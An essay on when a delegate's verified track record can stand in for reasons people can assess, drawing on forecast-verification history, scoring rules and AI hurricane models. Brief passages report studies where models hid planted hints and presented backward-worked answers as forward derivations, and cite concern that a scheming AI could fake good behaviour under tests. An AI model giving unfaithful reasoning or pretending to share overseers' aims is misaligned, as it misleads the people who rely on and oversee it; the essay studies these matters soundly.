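# Can a verified track record replace reasons we can assess?

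## What does it mean to trust a record instead of reasons?

People who let someone else predict or decide for them need grounds for expecting to benefit. Usually they ask for reasons. When the reasons are missing or too difficult to judge, they can look at how earlier predictions and decisions turned out, as patients do with surgeons, investors with fund managers, and almost everyone with weather forecasts. Philosophers of expertise ask whether such a record can fully replace reasons, and AI systems that outperform people have made the question a practical one.

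Suppose a farmers' cooperative with a full silo must either sell its grain now or store it until spring. One adviser says to store it. She points to a poor harvest abroad and low stocks at the mills, and the members can follow each step of her reasoning and argue with it. Over the years, 70 of her 100 calls were right. The other adviser says to sell. He mentions patterns in shipping data but can't explain his reasoning in a way the members can judge. However, 95 of his last 100 calls were right. If the two make their mistakes independently, he is right and she is wrong in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of cases, while she is right and he is wrong in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%, so when they disagree he is right about 89% of the time. Many members would still hesitate, and the calculation doesn't show that they would be foolish to, because it depends on his 95% accuracy holding for this decision too.

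Each adviser is a *delegate*, a person, institution or AI system that others entrust with predictions or decisions. The woman offers *assessable reasons*, which are grounds for a decision that the people relying on it can follow and judge for themselves. Whether reasons are assessable depends on the audience, and a shipping broker might understand the patterns that the farmers could not follow. The man has a *track record*, which is the full set of a delegate's past predictions or decisions, not just the best ones, each compared with what happened.

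### Why AI systems make the question pressing

Mathematics probably offers the purest reasons we can assess. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives grounds for belief that do not rest on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle check it alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, challenged that independence in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with its model Claude. Golden (2026) reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the result. Alpöge did not publish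 a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, expects that a proof that passes the computer's check will satisfy him too, but he told Golden that he does not yet understand it.

The farmers are worse off than Kontorovich because Lean can check proofs, but nothing comparable can check a diagnosis, a price forecast or a strategy. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that as AI systems grow more capable, not deferring to them becomes uncompetitive and increasingly infeasible, including on messy, open-ended work whose output people cannot effectively check.

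An AI system will produce reasons if asked. Language models commonly write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, but this text need not describe what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it names every factor that causally affected the answer and correctly describes how those factors worked together. Researchers can test this by replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that step. They can also slip a hint into the question and see whether the model mentions it. In one such experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though both models are now old. In another case, a trigonometry question came with the hint that the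 answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to a convenient intermediate value, then presented its work as an ordinary forward derivation.

These figures may overstate the problem, since Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that hint tests can do so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews some work that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. This is somewhat reassuring because people most want to see the reasons on hard tasks, though those are also the tasks where they are least able to judge the reasons.

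Readers are also not especially good at telling sound explanations from unsound ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied players who answered quiz questions together with AI systems. A rating of how coherent the AI's reasoning was could, by itself, separate right answers from wrong ones with 72% accuracy. But the players' choices followed surface features, and the use of quotations alone predicted which explanations they picked with 70% accuracy. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Written explanations were most harmful for participants with no experience of AI, who accepted 73.3% of the wrong suggestions that came with one.

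A bad reason can also accompany a good answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of news verification in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect rationales for correct labels. A reader who rejected every answer with a faulty rationale would have lost some correct ones.

### The inference from a record

People rely on the track records of simple machines without thinking about it, and they don't ask for reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that if a machine displays how long it will run, users learn how far to believe the display by noticing how often it matches the actual time.

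Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a more ambitious philosophical version, known as the track-record argument, which he traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person does best to adopt its view outright, because mixing in their own weaker judgement risks making the result less accurate. Whether the resulting belief is justified is a separate question, discussed most by reliabilists, who ground justification in processes that usually yield truths. The step from "has outperformed" to "will do well this time", however, needs five premises when written out in full.

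1. Someone scored the past cases fairly. This fails if the delegate marks its own work, or words its calls so loosely that any outcome fits.
2. Nobody selected the past cases for success. This fails if the delegate drops its bad calls, or if people hear only from the lucky few among many delegates.
3. The next case resembles the past ones. This fails when conditions change or the question lies outside the field in which the delegate earned its record.
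4. The outcome shows whether the decision was good. This fails when luck decides the result, or when nobody can see what the other choice would have brought.
5. The delegate's aims and incentives will stay the same. This fails when a new employer, a new fee or a bigger prize gives the delegate cause to act differently.

Fair scoring and the absence of selection depend largely on bookkeeping, so an outsider with the complete log can check much of both. The log must include every delegate's calls, not just those of the delegate being judged. If 1,000 advisers each guess at random on ten yes-or-no calls, about one will get all ten right, and that adviser is the one who will advertise. The grain adviser's record is too long for this to be a worry, because almost nobody gets 95 out of 100 calls right by guessing.

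It is harder to establish that a new case resembles those in the record. Lange lists a mismatch of domain first among his reasons not to defer to an AI system, before evidence of bias and disagreement from a comparable authority. Distance in time raises a similar difficulty. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that AI systems start collecting records early so that people can evaluate their trustworthiness later. It also predicts that forecasts more than a year ahead will have no known outcomes to train on, so forecasters will have to generalise from what worked over shorter periods.

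Delegation can itself make the next case different from the last. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *reach* for the acts available to an agent. It notes that an agent with more reach runs into problems its principal (the person handing over the decision) would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. An accurate record on the narrower set of problems may be little evidence of how the agent will do on the wider one.

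### Competence, honesty about uncertainty, and loyalty

Even when a record passes every test, we still have to ask which of the delegate's qualities it shows. A delegate is competent if its calls are right more often than the ones people could make themselves or get elsewhere. It is honest about uncertainty if it conveys how likely it is to be wrong, so that about seven in ten of the calls it makes with 70% confidence are right. It is loyal if it uses its abilities for the people who rely on it.

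An adviser can easily have some of these qualities without others. One who calls every forecast certain and is right 95 times in 100 is very competent, but misleading about the other five. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" about every coin toss is honest but not useful. *Credible LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction between credible experts, who know their field and tell the truth about it, and trustworthy experts, who must also consider the good of the person they advise and so may give different advice.

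The distinction between competence and loyalty matters most here. Suppose the grain adviser takes a job with a miller who buys from the cooperative. His 95 correct calls remain correct, and he still knows better than anyone where the price is heading. But he now gains when the members sell cheaply, a temptation he never faced while building his record.

In a small model from Herrmann and colleagues, two states of the world are equally likely, and a principal can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she chooses alone, her expected payoff is 0. An agent assigns 80% probability to the true state when it is the first and 90% when it is the second. If the agent shares her aims, it always picks the winning bet, so she gains 1 by letting it choose. If it has the same beliefs but opposite aims, it always picks the losing bet, and she loses 1. A score of the agent's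 beliefs would be the same in both cases.

The general results follow the same pattern. Suppose first that principal and agent have the same aims and face the same problems. Herrmann and colleagues, building on earlier work by Dorst and others, show that she should then be willing to hand over any decision whatever exactly when she has *total trust* in its beliefs. On learning that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect the same:

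E[X | the agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

If the delegate's aims may differ from ours, delegation on that scale also requires near-perfect alignment of values. Narrower delegation requires much less. For a limited task, a skilled delegate with slightly different aims can do better than an incompetent one who fully shares ours. People sensibly use financial advisers despite the conflict of interest over fees, because the adviser's competence outweighs it.

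A record of decisions, unlike a record of forecasts, gives some evidence of loyalty, but it covers only the temptations that have already arisen. A delegate may behave well until it would gain from betrayal. Redwood Research therefore treats effectiveness on key tasks and the absence of *scheming* (an AI's pretending to share its overseers' aims while it works towards others) as separate requirements, and warns that tests of behaviour can be highly misleading if the system is faking. Koskinen would object to words such as "loyalty" and "betrayal". She argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that AI applications are not agents of the kind that trust requires, so scientists can only rely on them, and that this reliance is blind because the systems are opaque. But a system can still steer towards something its users do not want, whether or not anyone calls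 that disloyal.

### The case for asking questions

Most of the time, people do not keep records of one another's performance. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, say that people instead ask for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, request clarification, and notice when today's story contradicts yesterday's. Nobody can inspect a colleague's neurons, but people still manage to live and work together. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way, questioning them continuously as we use them.

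Their argument also somewhat weakens the force of the findings on unfaithful explanations. Decades of psychology suggest that people, too, often make up plausible accounts of their choices after the fact, with no access to the process behind those choices. On this view, human explanations are still useful because listeners probe them instead of taking them at face value.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of exchange. In the loan-approval experiment in the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made 15 decisions with each AI system and then rated their trust on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 2.98 for systems that gave no explanation and 4.22 for systems that participants could question. But these ratings measure the trust people feel, which a fluent system might gain without deserving it. Explanations swayed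 novices most, while experts' trust better matched the systems they used.

Chater and Myers concede that a system could pass every check of this kind and still be unreliable or be deceiving its questioners. Questioning mostly tests whether replies are consistent with one another, and consistent replies can all be false, whereas a record compares replies with what happened. Questioning has the advantage on the case at hand. Lange allows users to withhold deference when they have evidence that the authority plausibly did not consider, and asking is often the quickest way to find out whether it did. A member of the cooperative who has heard that the port closed on Monday can ask the second adviser whether his shipping data run past the weekend. She can judge the answer without understanding the rest of his method.

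## How do meteorologists score a forecast?

The grain adviser got 95 of his last 100 calls right, but the members can't tell how good that is until they know how many someone with no knowledge of the market would have got right. Meteorologists had the same problem with tornado forecasts. From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) puts the results in one table.

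| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornado" every time. But he would then have missed all 51 tornadoes. His actual forecasts clearly showed some skill, since tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others.

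Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 easy successes and dividing the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or observed, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. He then subtracted the hits expected by chance. Issuing 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions would produce, on average, 100 × 51/2,803 ≈ 1.8 hits. Subtracting these from both the numerator and the denominator gives Finley a score of 0.216.

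The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made a fraction i of the forecasts, and that someone who says "tornado" at random, a fraction r of the time, made the rest. Warnings would then precede i + (1 − i)r of the tornadoes and (1 − i)r of the quiet periods. The difference is i, so for Finley i = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

The two measures differ so much mainly because they treat false alarms differently. With 72 more false alarms, Finley's score would have dropped to 0.13 on Gilbert's measure, but only to 0.50 on Peirce's. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research therefore warns that Peirce's measure gives too much weight to hits when events are rare. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a false alarm costs. Peirce recognized this and added a formula for the average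 profit per forecast. On Finley's figures, acting on the warnings would have been profitable for anyone who saved at least 2.6 times as much from a hit as they lost through a false alarm.

The German climatologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that a single number could express the worth of a set of forecasts, and thought trying to find one was almost as hopeless as putting a number on the worth of a person or a nation. He preferred to tabulate the weather that followed each kind of forecast. In Hamburg in the summer of 1883, cold weather followed 50% of the "warm" forecasts made a month ahead and 54% of the "cold" ones, so these forecasts gave people almost no information. For the daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

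### Scoring probabilities

A yes-or-no forecast leaves out how sure the forecaster is. In 1906 W. E. Cooke suggested attaching a number from 1 to 5 to each forecast, according to WMO's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*. A 4 meant that the forecaster might be wrong about one time in ten, and a 3 meant that he would probably be wrong about four times in ten. Anyone who kept the forecasts could check whether those error rates were right.

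The score that meteorologists still use for such forecasts came from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to say anything other than what they thought. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

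BS = average of (f − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier himself added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large.)

Suppose rain falls on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. A's squared error is 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry one, so A scores (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09)/100 = 0.21. Forecaster B says 90% on 20 days, 18 of which are wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. B scores (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.7225 + 68 × 0.0225)/100 = 0.12.

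A's forecast is the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens overall. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls the score of such a forecast the score to beat. A forecaster's *skill* is the percentage by which their score is lower than that one. B scores 0.12 and A scores 0.21, so B's skill is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or 43%.

Both forecasters have perfect *calibration*, which means that their stated probabilities agree with the frequencies. Rain fell on 30% of the days when A said 30%, on 90% of the days when B said 90%, and on 15% of the days when B said 15%. But only B has *resolution*, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't. To see how the two combine, group the days by forecast. Let w be a group's share of all days, f its forecast, o the frequency of rain in the group and b the base rate. Then

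BS = sum of w(f − o)² − sum of w(o − b)² + b(1 − b)

or calibration error, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives a short derivation. Within each group, the average squared error is the squared gap between forecast and frequency, (f − o)², plus the variance of the outcomes, o(1 − o). Averaged over all groups, that variance equals the total variance b(1 − b) minus the variance between groups, which is the resolution. The total variance depends only on the weather, so no forecaster can reduce it.

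A third forecaster, C, picks out the same 20 days as B but says 100% on those days and 0% on the rest.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0% |
| B: 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 43% |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 33% |

C's fault is easier to correct than A's. Anyone with a long enough record of C's forecasts could read "100%" as 90% and "0%" as 15% to get B's forecasts. Nobody can correct A's forecasts this way, because A gives the same forecast on wet days and dry ones. In the terms used earlier for advisers, calibration shows honesty about uncertainty, and resolution is closer to competence.

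Resolution alone can mislead, though, because it doesn't measure whether forecasts point in the right direction. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time has the highest resolution possible. In the rain example, that forecaster's resolution would be 0.21, but the calibration error and Brier score would both be 1. Someone who knew the record could do very well by believing the opposite of each forecast.

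Finley's forecasts look poor by this standard. If we read them as 100% and 0%, he scores 0.034, whereas a constant forecast of 1.8% would have scored 0.018, so his skill is about −90%. If he had instead said 28% and 0.9%, the frequencies with which tornadoes followed his two kinds of forecast, his skill would have been +14%, although he would have known no more about tornadoes. He could not have known those two numbers in March 1884 because he needed a record to find them.

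The first forecasters to use Brier's score had much the same trouble. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and it rained after only half of those that put the chance at 80% or more. He attributed some of the early complaints about the score to forecasters' disillusionment at discovering how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence. Forecasters later improved, and according to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when forecasters gave rain a 70% chance, it rained 70% of the time.

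### Why it pays to be honest

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with the first attempt to devise a rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956.

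The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but says q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so reporting any probability other than the one they believe makes their expected score worse.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a weather service penalized forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% would then expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for forecasting 30%, but only 0.30 for forecasting 0%. Forecasters who wanted the best score would therefore forecast 0% whenever they thought rain less likely than not.

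There are many proper scores, and they can rank forecasters differently. The *logarithmic score*, another strictly proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. C said 0% on 12 days when it rained, so C's penalty is infinite and C comes last, behind even A, whereas the Brier score puts C well ahead of A. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in the ranking of imperfect forecasters can persist however much data there is, and they see no way to avoid this. People who rely on a record therefore have to choose the score that fits their use, and choosing it before they see the results is much safer.

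Properness also covers only what the forecaster gains or loses through the score. A broadcaster still has a reason to overstate the chance of rain if viewers resent getting wet without warning more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need.

### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy, who did much of the modern work on scoring forecasts, distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really thinks, *quality* is the match between forecasts and what happens, and *value* is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions.

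Outsiders can measure a forecast's quality, but they can't check its consistency with the forecaster's private judgement. The best they can do is use a proper score, so that the forecaster can't expect to score better by reporting something other than that judgement. A forecaster can also be inconsistent without meaning to deceive, for example by announcing "rain" when they think rain is 70% likely. In a passage quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy calls this common practice of leaving uncertainty out of forecasts an extreme form of inconsistency, and says that it generally does the greatest possible damage to quality and value.

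A forecast's value is how useful it is, which its score may not reflect. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. Conversely, a computer model might predict scattered thunderstorms in a region but put them in the wrong spots. That prediction would do poorly on most scores, but it could still help a forecaster write a good public forecast.

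The value of a forecast also depends on who is using it. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), recommends taking precautions whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a farmer can cover her hay for £10 a day and loses £20 whenever rain falls on it uncovered. She should cover it when the chance of rain is above 50%. Over the 100 days, A never gives a chance that high, so she never covers the hay and loses £600. With B's forecasts, she pays £200 to cover it on 20 days and loses £240 on the 12 wet days that B thought unlikely, for a total of £440. Perfect forecasts would have brought the total down to £300, so B's forecasts give her a little over half of the possible saving.

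Her neighbour has better hay and would lose £100 each time, so he should cover it whenever the chance is above 10%. Both of B's numbers are above 10%. He covers his hay every day whichever forecaster he listens to, so B's 43% skill is worth nothing to him.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing decisions. Murphy also warns that value may fall as quality rises if people don't take the several aspects of quality into account. A good score is therefore a reason to believe a delegate's forecasts, but people who also hand over the decision need to know that the delegate is weighing their costs and losses, not someone else's.

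### The forecaster's dilemma

Outside weather services, people mostly judge forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the attention that economists received after 2008 for having predicted the financial crisis, and the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in Italy in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the Supreme Court in Rome later acquitted the scientists.

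Asking who saw a disaster coming can reward forecasters who always raise the alarm, if we check forecasts only when the disaster happened. Suppose people check the rain forecasts only on the 30 days when it rained. A scores 0.49 and B about 0.30, but a forecaster who says "100% chance of rain" every day gets a perfect 0. Over all 100 days, that forecaster would have scored 0.70, far worse than A. The proof that honesty gives the best expected score no longer applies, because the term (1 − p)q², the penalty for raising the alarm on a dry day, has disappeared.

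Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma* and show it in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly and forecast it. An "extremist" knew it just as well but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the first forecaster.

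The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When enough of the outcome was predictable, the honest forecaster scored better even when only extreme outcomes were counted. Judging forecasters only by disasters is therefore most misleading when disasters are hardest to predict, which is also when people most want to find someone who predicted them.

Judging forecasts only on the days when the event happened is unfair to good forecasters, even if nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted the rush. If the shop looks only at its busiest days, perfectly calibrated forecasts will seem too low. Similarly, B is calibrated, but B's average forecast on the days when it rained was only 60%.

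People who care most about disasters can safely sort the record by forecast instead of by outcome, and check how often floods followed forecasts that gave them a high chance. They can also ask for the probability that a river will exceed each of several heights, and give the greatest heights more weight in the score. The score remains proper because it still counts every day, including those when the river stayed low.

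When Lerch and colleagues scored their simulated forecasters with these weights, the honest forecaster came out ahead again. But with all the weight on the top 5%, its score of 0.018 was only slightly better than the 0.019 of a forecaster with no information about the individual case. Weighting can remove the reward for exaggeration, but a few extreme events still provide less information than thousands of ordinary ones.

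### The routines behind a record

A proper score is reliable only if the log of forecasts is reliable. Weather services issue forecasts on a fixed schedule, before the period they cover, so that nobody can rewrite a forecast afterwards and forecasters cannot choose when to make one. H. H. Clayton, an American meteorologist who wrote about scoring in the years after Finley, noticed that people who forecast irregularly may do so mostly when the weather is settled and easy to predict.

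For the same reason, a fair comparison uses the same cases for everyone. Since A and B forecast the same 100 days, we can calculate the difference between their squared errors each day and check whether the average difference is large compared with its day-to-day variation. B's average lead is 0.09, which is about 3.9 times its standard error if the days are independent, so it is very unlikely to be luck. After ten days with the same proportions of results, the lead would have been only about 1.2 times its standard error, and luck could still have explained it. Outsiders can run such comparisons when the forecasts are public. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* compared the sources available to people in Oklahoma City and found that one source had the smallest errors in minimum temperature at every lead time and another had the largest.

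The comparison also needs a simple baseline. Meteorologists usually choose the long-term average for the place and season, or *persistence*, the assumption that the latest conditions will continue. A poorly chosen baseline can make an unskilled forecaster look skilled. Suppose it rains on 5% of days in a desert town and on 55% of days in a coastal one. A forecaster who always says 5% in the desert and 55% on the coast knows only the two climates. But if someone pools the towns and uses their combined base rate of 30% as the baseline, this forecaster appears to have a skill of 30%. The Joint Working Group warns against such pooling and recommends splitting the record into groups of similar cases, as long as each group remains large enough.

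People must also agree on what happened. Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if one or more funnel-shaped clouds clearly passed through the district during the forecast period. He had more than 800 reporting stations and still thought them too few. An unreported tornado could turn a hit into a false alarm, or a miss into a correct "no tornado". Clayton wanted weather services to publish clear definitions of each kind of weather and state exactly how much latitude they allowed, so that personal judgement could not affect the result. Modern observations also contain errors. The Joint Working Group considers it tolerable to ignore these errors if they are much smaller than the forecast errors, and notes that even flawed observations can show which of two forecasts is better.

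Meteorologists in the 1880s and 1890s disagreed about whether forecasts should be judged by their outcomes. Murphy describes a meteorologist named Hazen, who argued in 1892 that an expert should judge a forecast from the weather map the forecaster had used, not from later maps. Hazen was in effect asking for reasons that other meteorologists could assess. His method has the advantage of not blaming a forecaster for bad luck, but it would also pass a forecast that followed from a mistaken theory if the expert shared the theory. Most of the others, including Clayton and Köppen, preferred numbers and stated rules.

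Finally, someone has to publish all the errors. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* website lists the individual errors in the centre's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go and how strong they would be, from 1970 to 2025. These are matched to the errors of two simple statistical models on the same storms, so anyone can calculate the centre's skill independently. Forecasters can use this kind of record to judge a newcomer, such as an AI hurricane model, by the same standard as themselves.

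### Why the method suits weather

These routines work well for weather partly because it provides so many forecasts to check. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day for a year has 365 results. A service that covers hundreds of towns has far more, though neighbouring towns often share the same rain, so their results aren't fully independent. But even a large set of forecasts may include few of the events being forecast. Finley made 2,803 forecasts in three months, and a tornado occurred on only 51 of those occasions.

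The results also come quickly and in public. Anyone, including people who distrust the forecaster, can see by the next night whether it rained. Within a season, a service can find out that it rained on only 60% of the days when it forecast an 80% chance, and correct its forecasts while the same people and methods are still in place.

It matters just as much that forecasts don't change the weather. Predicting rain doesn't make it more likely, so the outcome is a fair test of the forecast. But if enough farmers store their grain on the grain adviser's advice, the price may rise because they stored it, making his prediction look better than it was. Weather forecasts can also affect how much harm a storm does. A hurricane warning can lead a town to evacuate, so a low death toll afterwards is poor evidence that the forecaster exaggerated. The hurricane's position and wind speed remain a fair test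 because the warning doesn't affect them.

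## Why do hurricane forecasters rely on AI models they cannot explain?

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have long relied on physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern its motion. In 2025 they also began using AI models in their live forecasts. These models start from the same state but predict what comes next from patterns in decades of past weather.

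The most accurate of these models came from Google DeepMind, whose own researchers can't fully explain why it works so well. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says the company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. Its grid has squares 28 kilometres across, making it about a hundred times coarser than the grids of traditional models. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength mainly required a fine grid. A smaller version with 111-kilometre squares also did well, and the company calls the reason for this an open research question. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says that not knowing why the model is right makes him and his colleagues "a little uncomfortable".

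### How the Hurricane Center took up the model

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then the Hurricane Center's science officer, said that staff and outside partners tested the AI tools before anyone used them for operational decisions. They compared the tools' forecasts with what had happened. During the 2025 season, forecasters began consulting the tools alongside the older models. Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning and building trust, in which forecasters found out how the new models behaved in different situations and where they were weak. He expected a fuller account of why the models produce their answers to take a few more years, so the Hurricane Center adopted them before it had that explanation.

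Google DeepMind tested its model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The results appeared in Nature in August 2026, in a paper Google lists as *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*. Tests on past storms are useful, but live forecasts are better evidence, because developers who already know where the storms went can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them.

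The model's best-known live success in 2025 was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October. Hogsett said the AI models settled very early on its likely track and strength. He also warned against judging a tool by one storm and said the traditional models had done better on others.

### The scores for 2025

After each season, the Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with its best reconstruction of every storm. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles. Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds, in knots. Each column below compares the models on the same set of Atlantic forecasts. The baseline is a simple statistical model.

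| Atlantic, 2025 | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| US global physics-based model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
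| US regional hurricane model | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 174 | 104 | 59 |

In three-day forecasts, DeepMind's track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and 35% smaller than the European physics-based model's. It roughly matched the official forecast on wind speed. The official forecasters had DeepMind's output for much of the season, so they could have improved their three-day tracks by copying it. But they couldn't have known this in advance, because the model had no record of live forecasts when the season began.

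The samples are effectively smaller than the forecast counts because the Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours, and consecutive forecasts for the same storm are likely to share much of their error. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and the comparison leaves out the first two because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The 103 three-day forecasts therefore come from about 11 storms, and the 59 five-day forecasts probably come from fewer. With so few storms, DeepMind's 3% deficit at five days is very weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

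In the eastern North Pacific, which provides a partly independent check, DeepMind's track error was 14% smaller than the official forecast's at three days (87 forecasts) and 22% smaller at five days (49 forecasts). Its wind forecasts were worse than the official ones at every range, with an average error at three days of 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecast. The model was therefore better on track at three days in both oceans, but the wind results differed between the two.

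Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. In the Atlantic over 2023–25, it was more skilful than every model with three years of forecasts to compare. But DeepMind's was not among them, and the 2025 track scores contradict Hogsett's claim.

### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

A second season removed some of the doubt about small samples. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. Its wind speed forecasts were again about as accurate as the official ones, while HCCA, a weighted blend of several models, had the most accurate wind speed forecasts.

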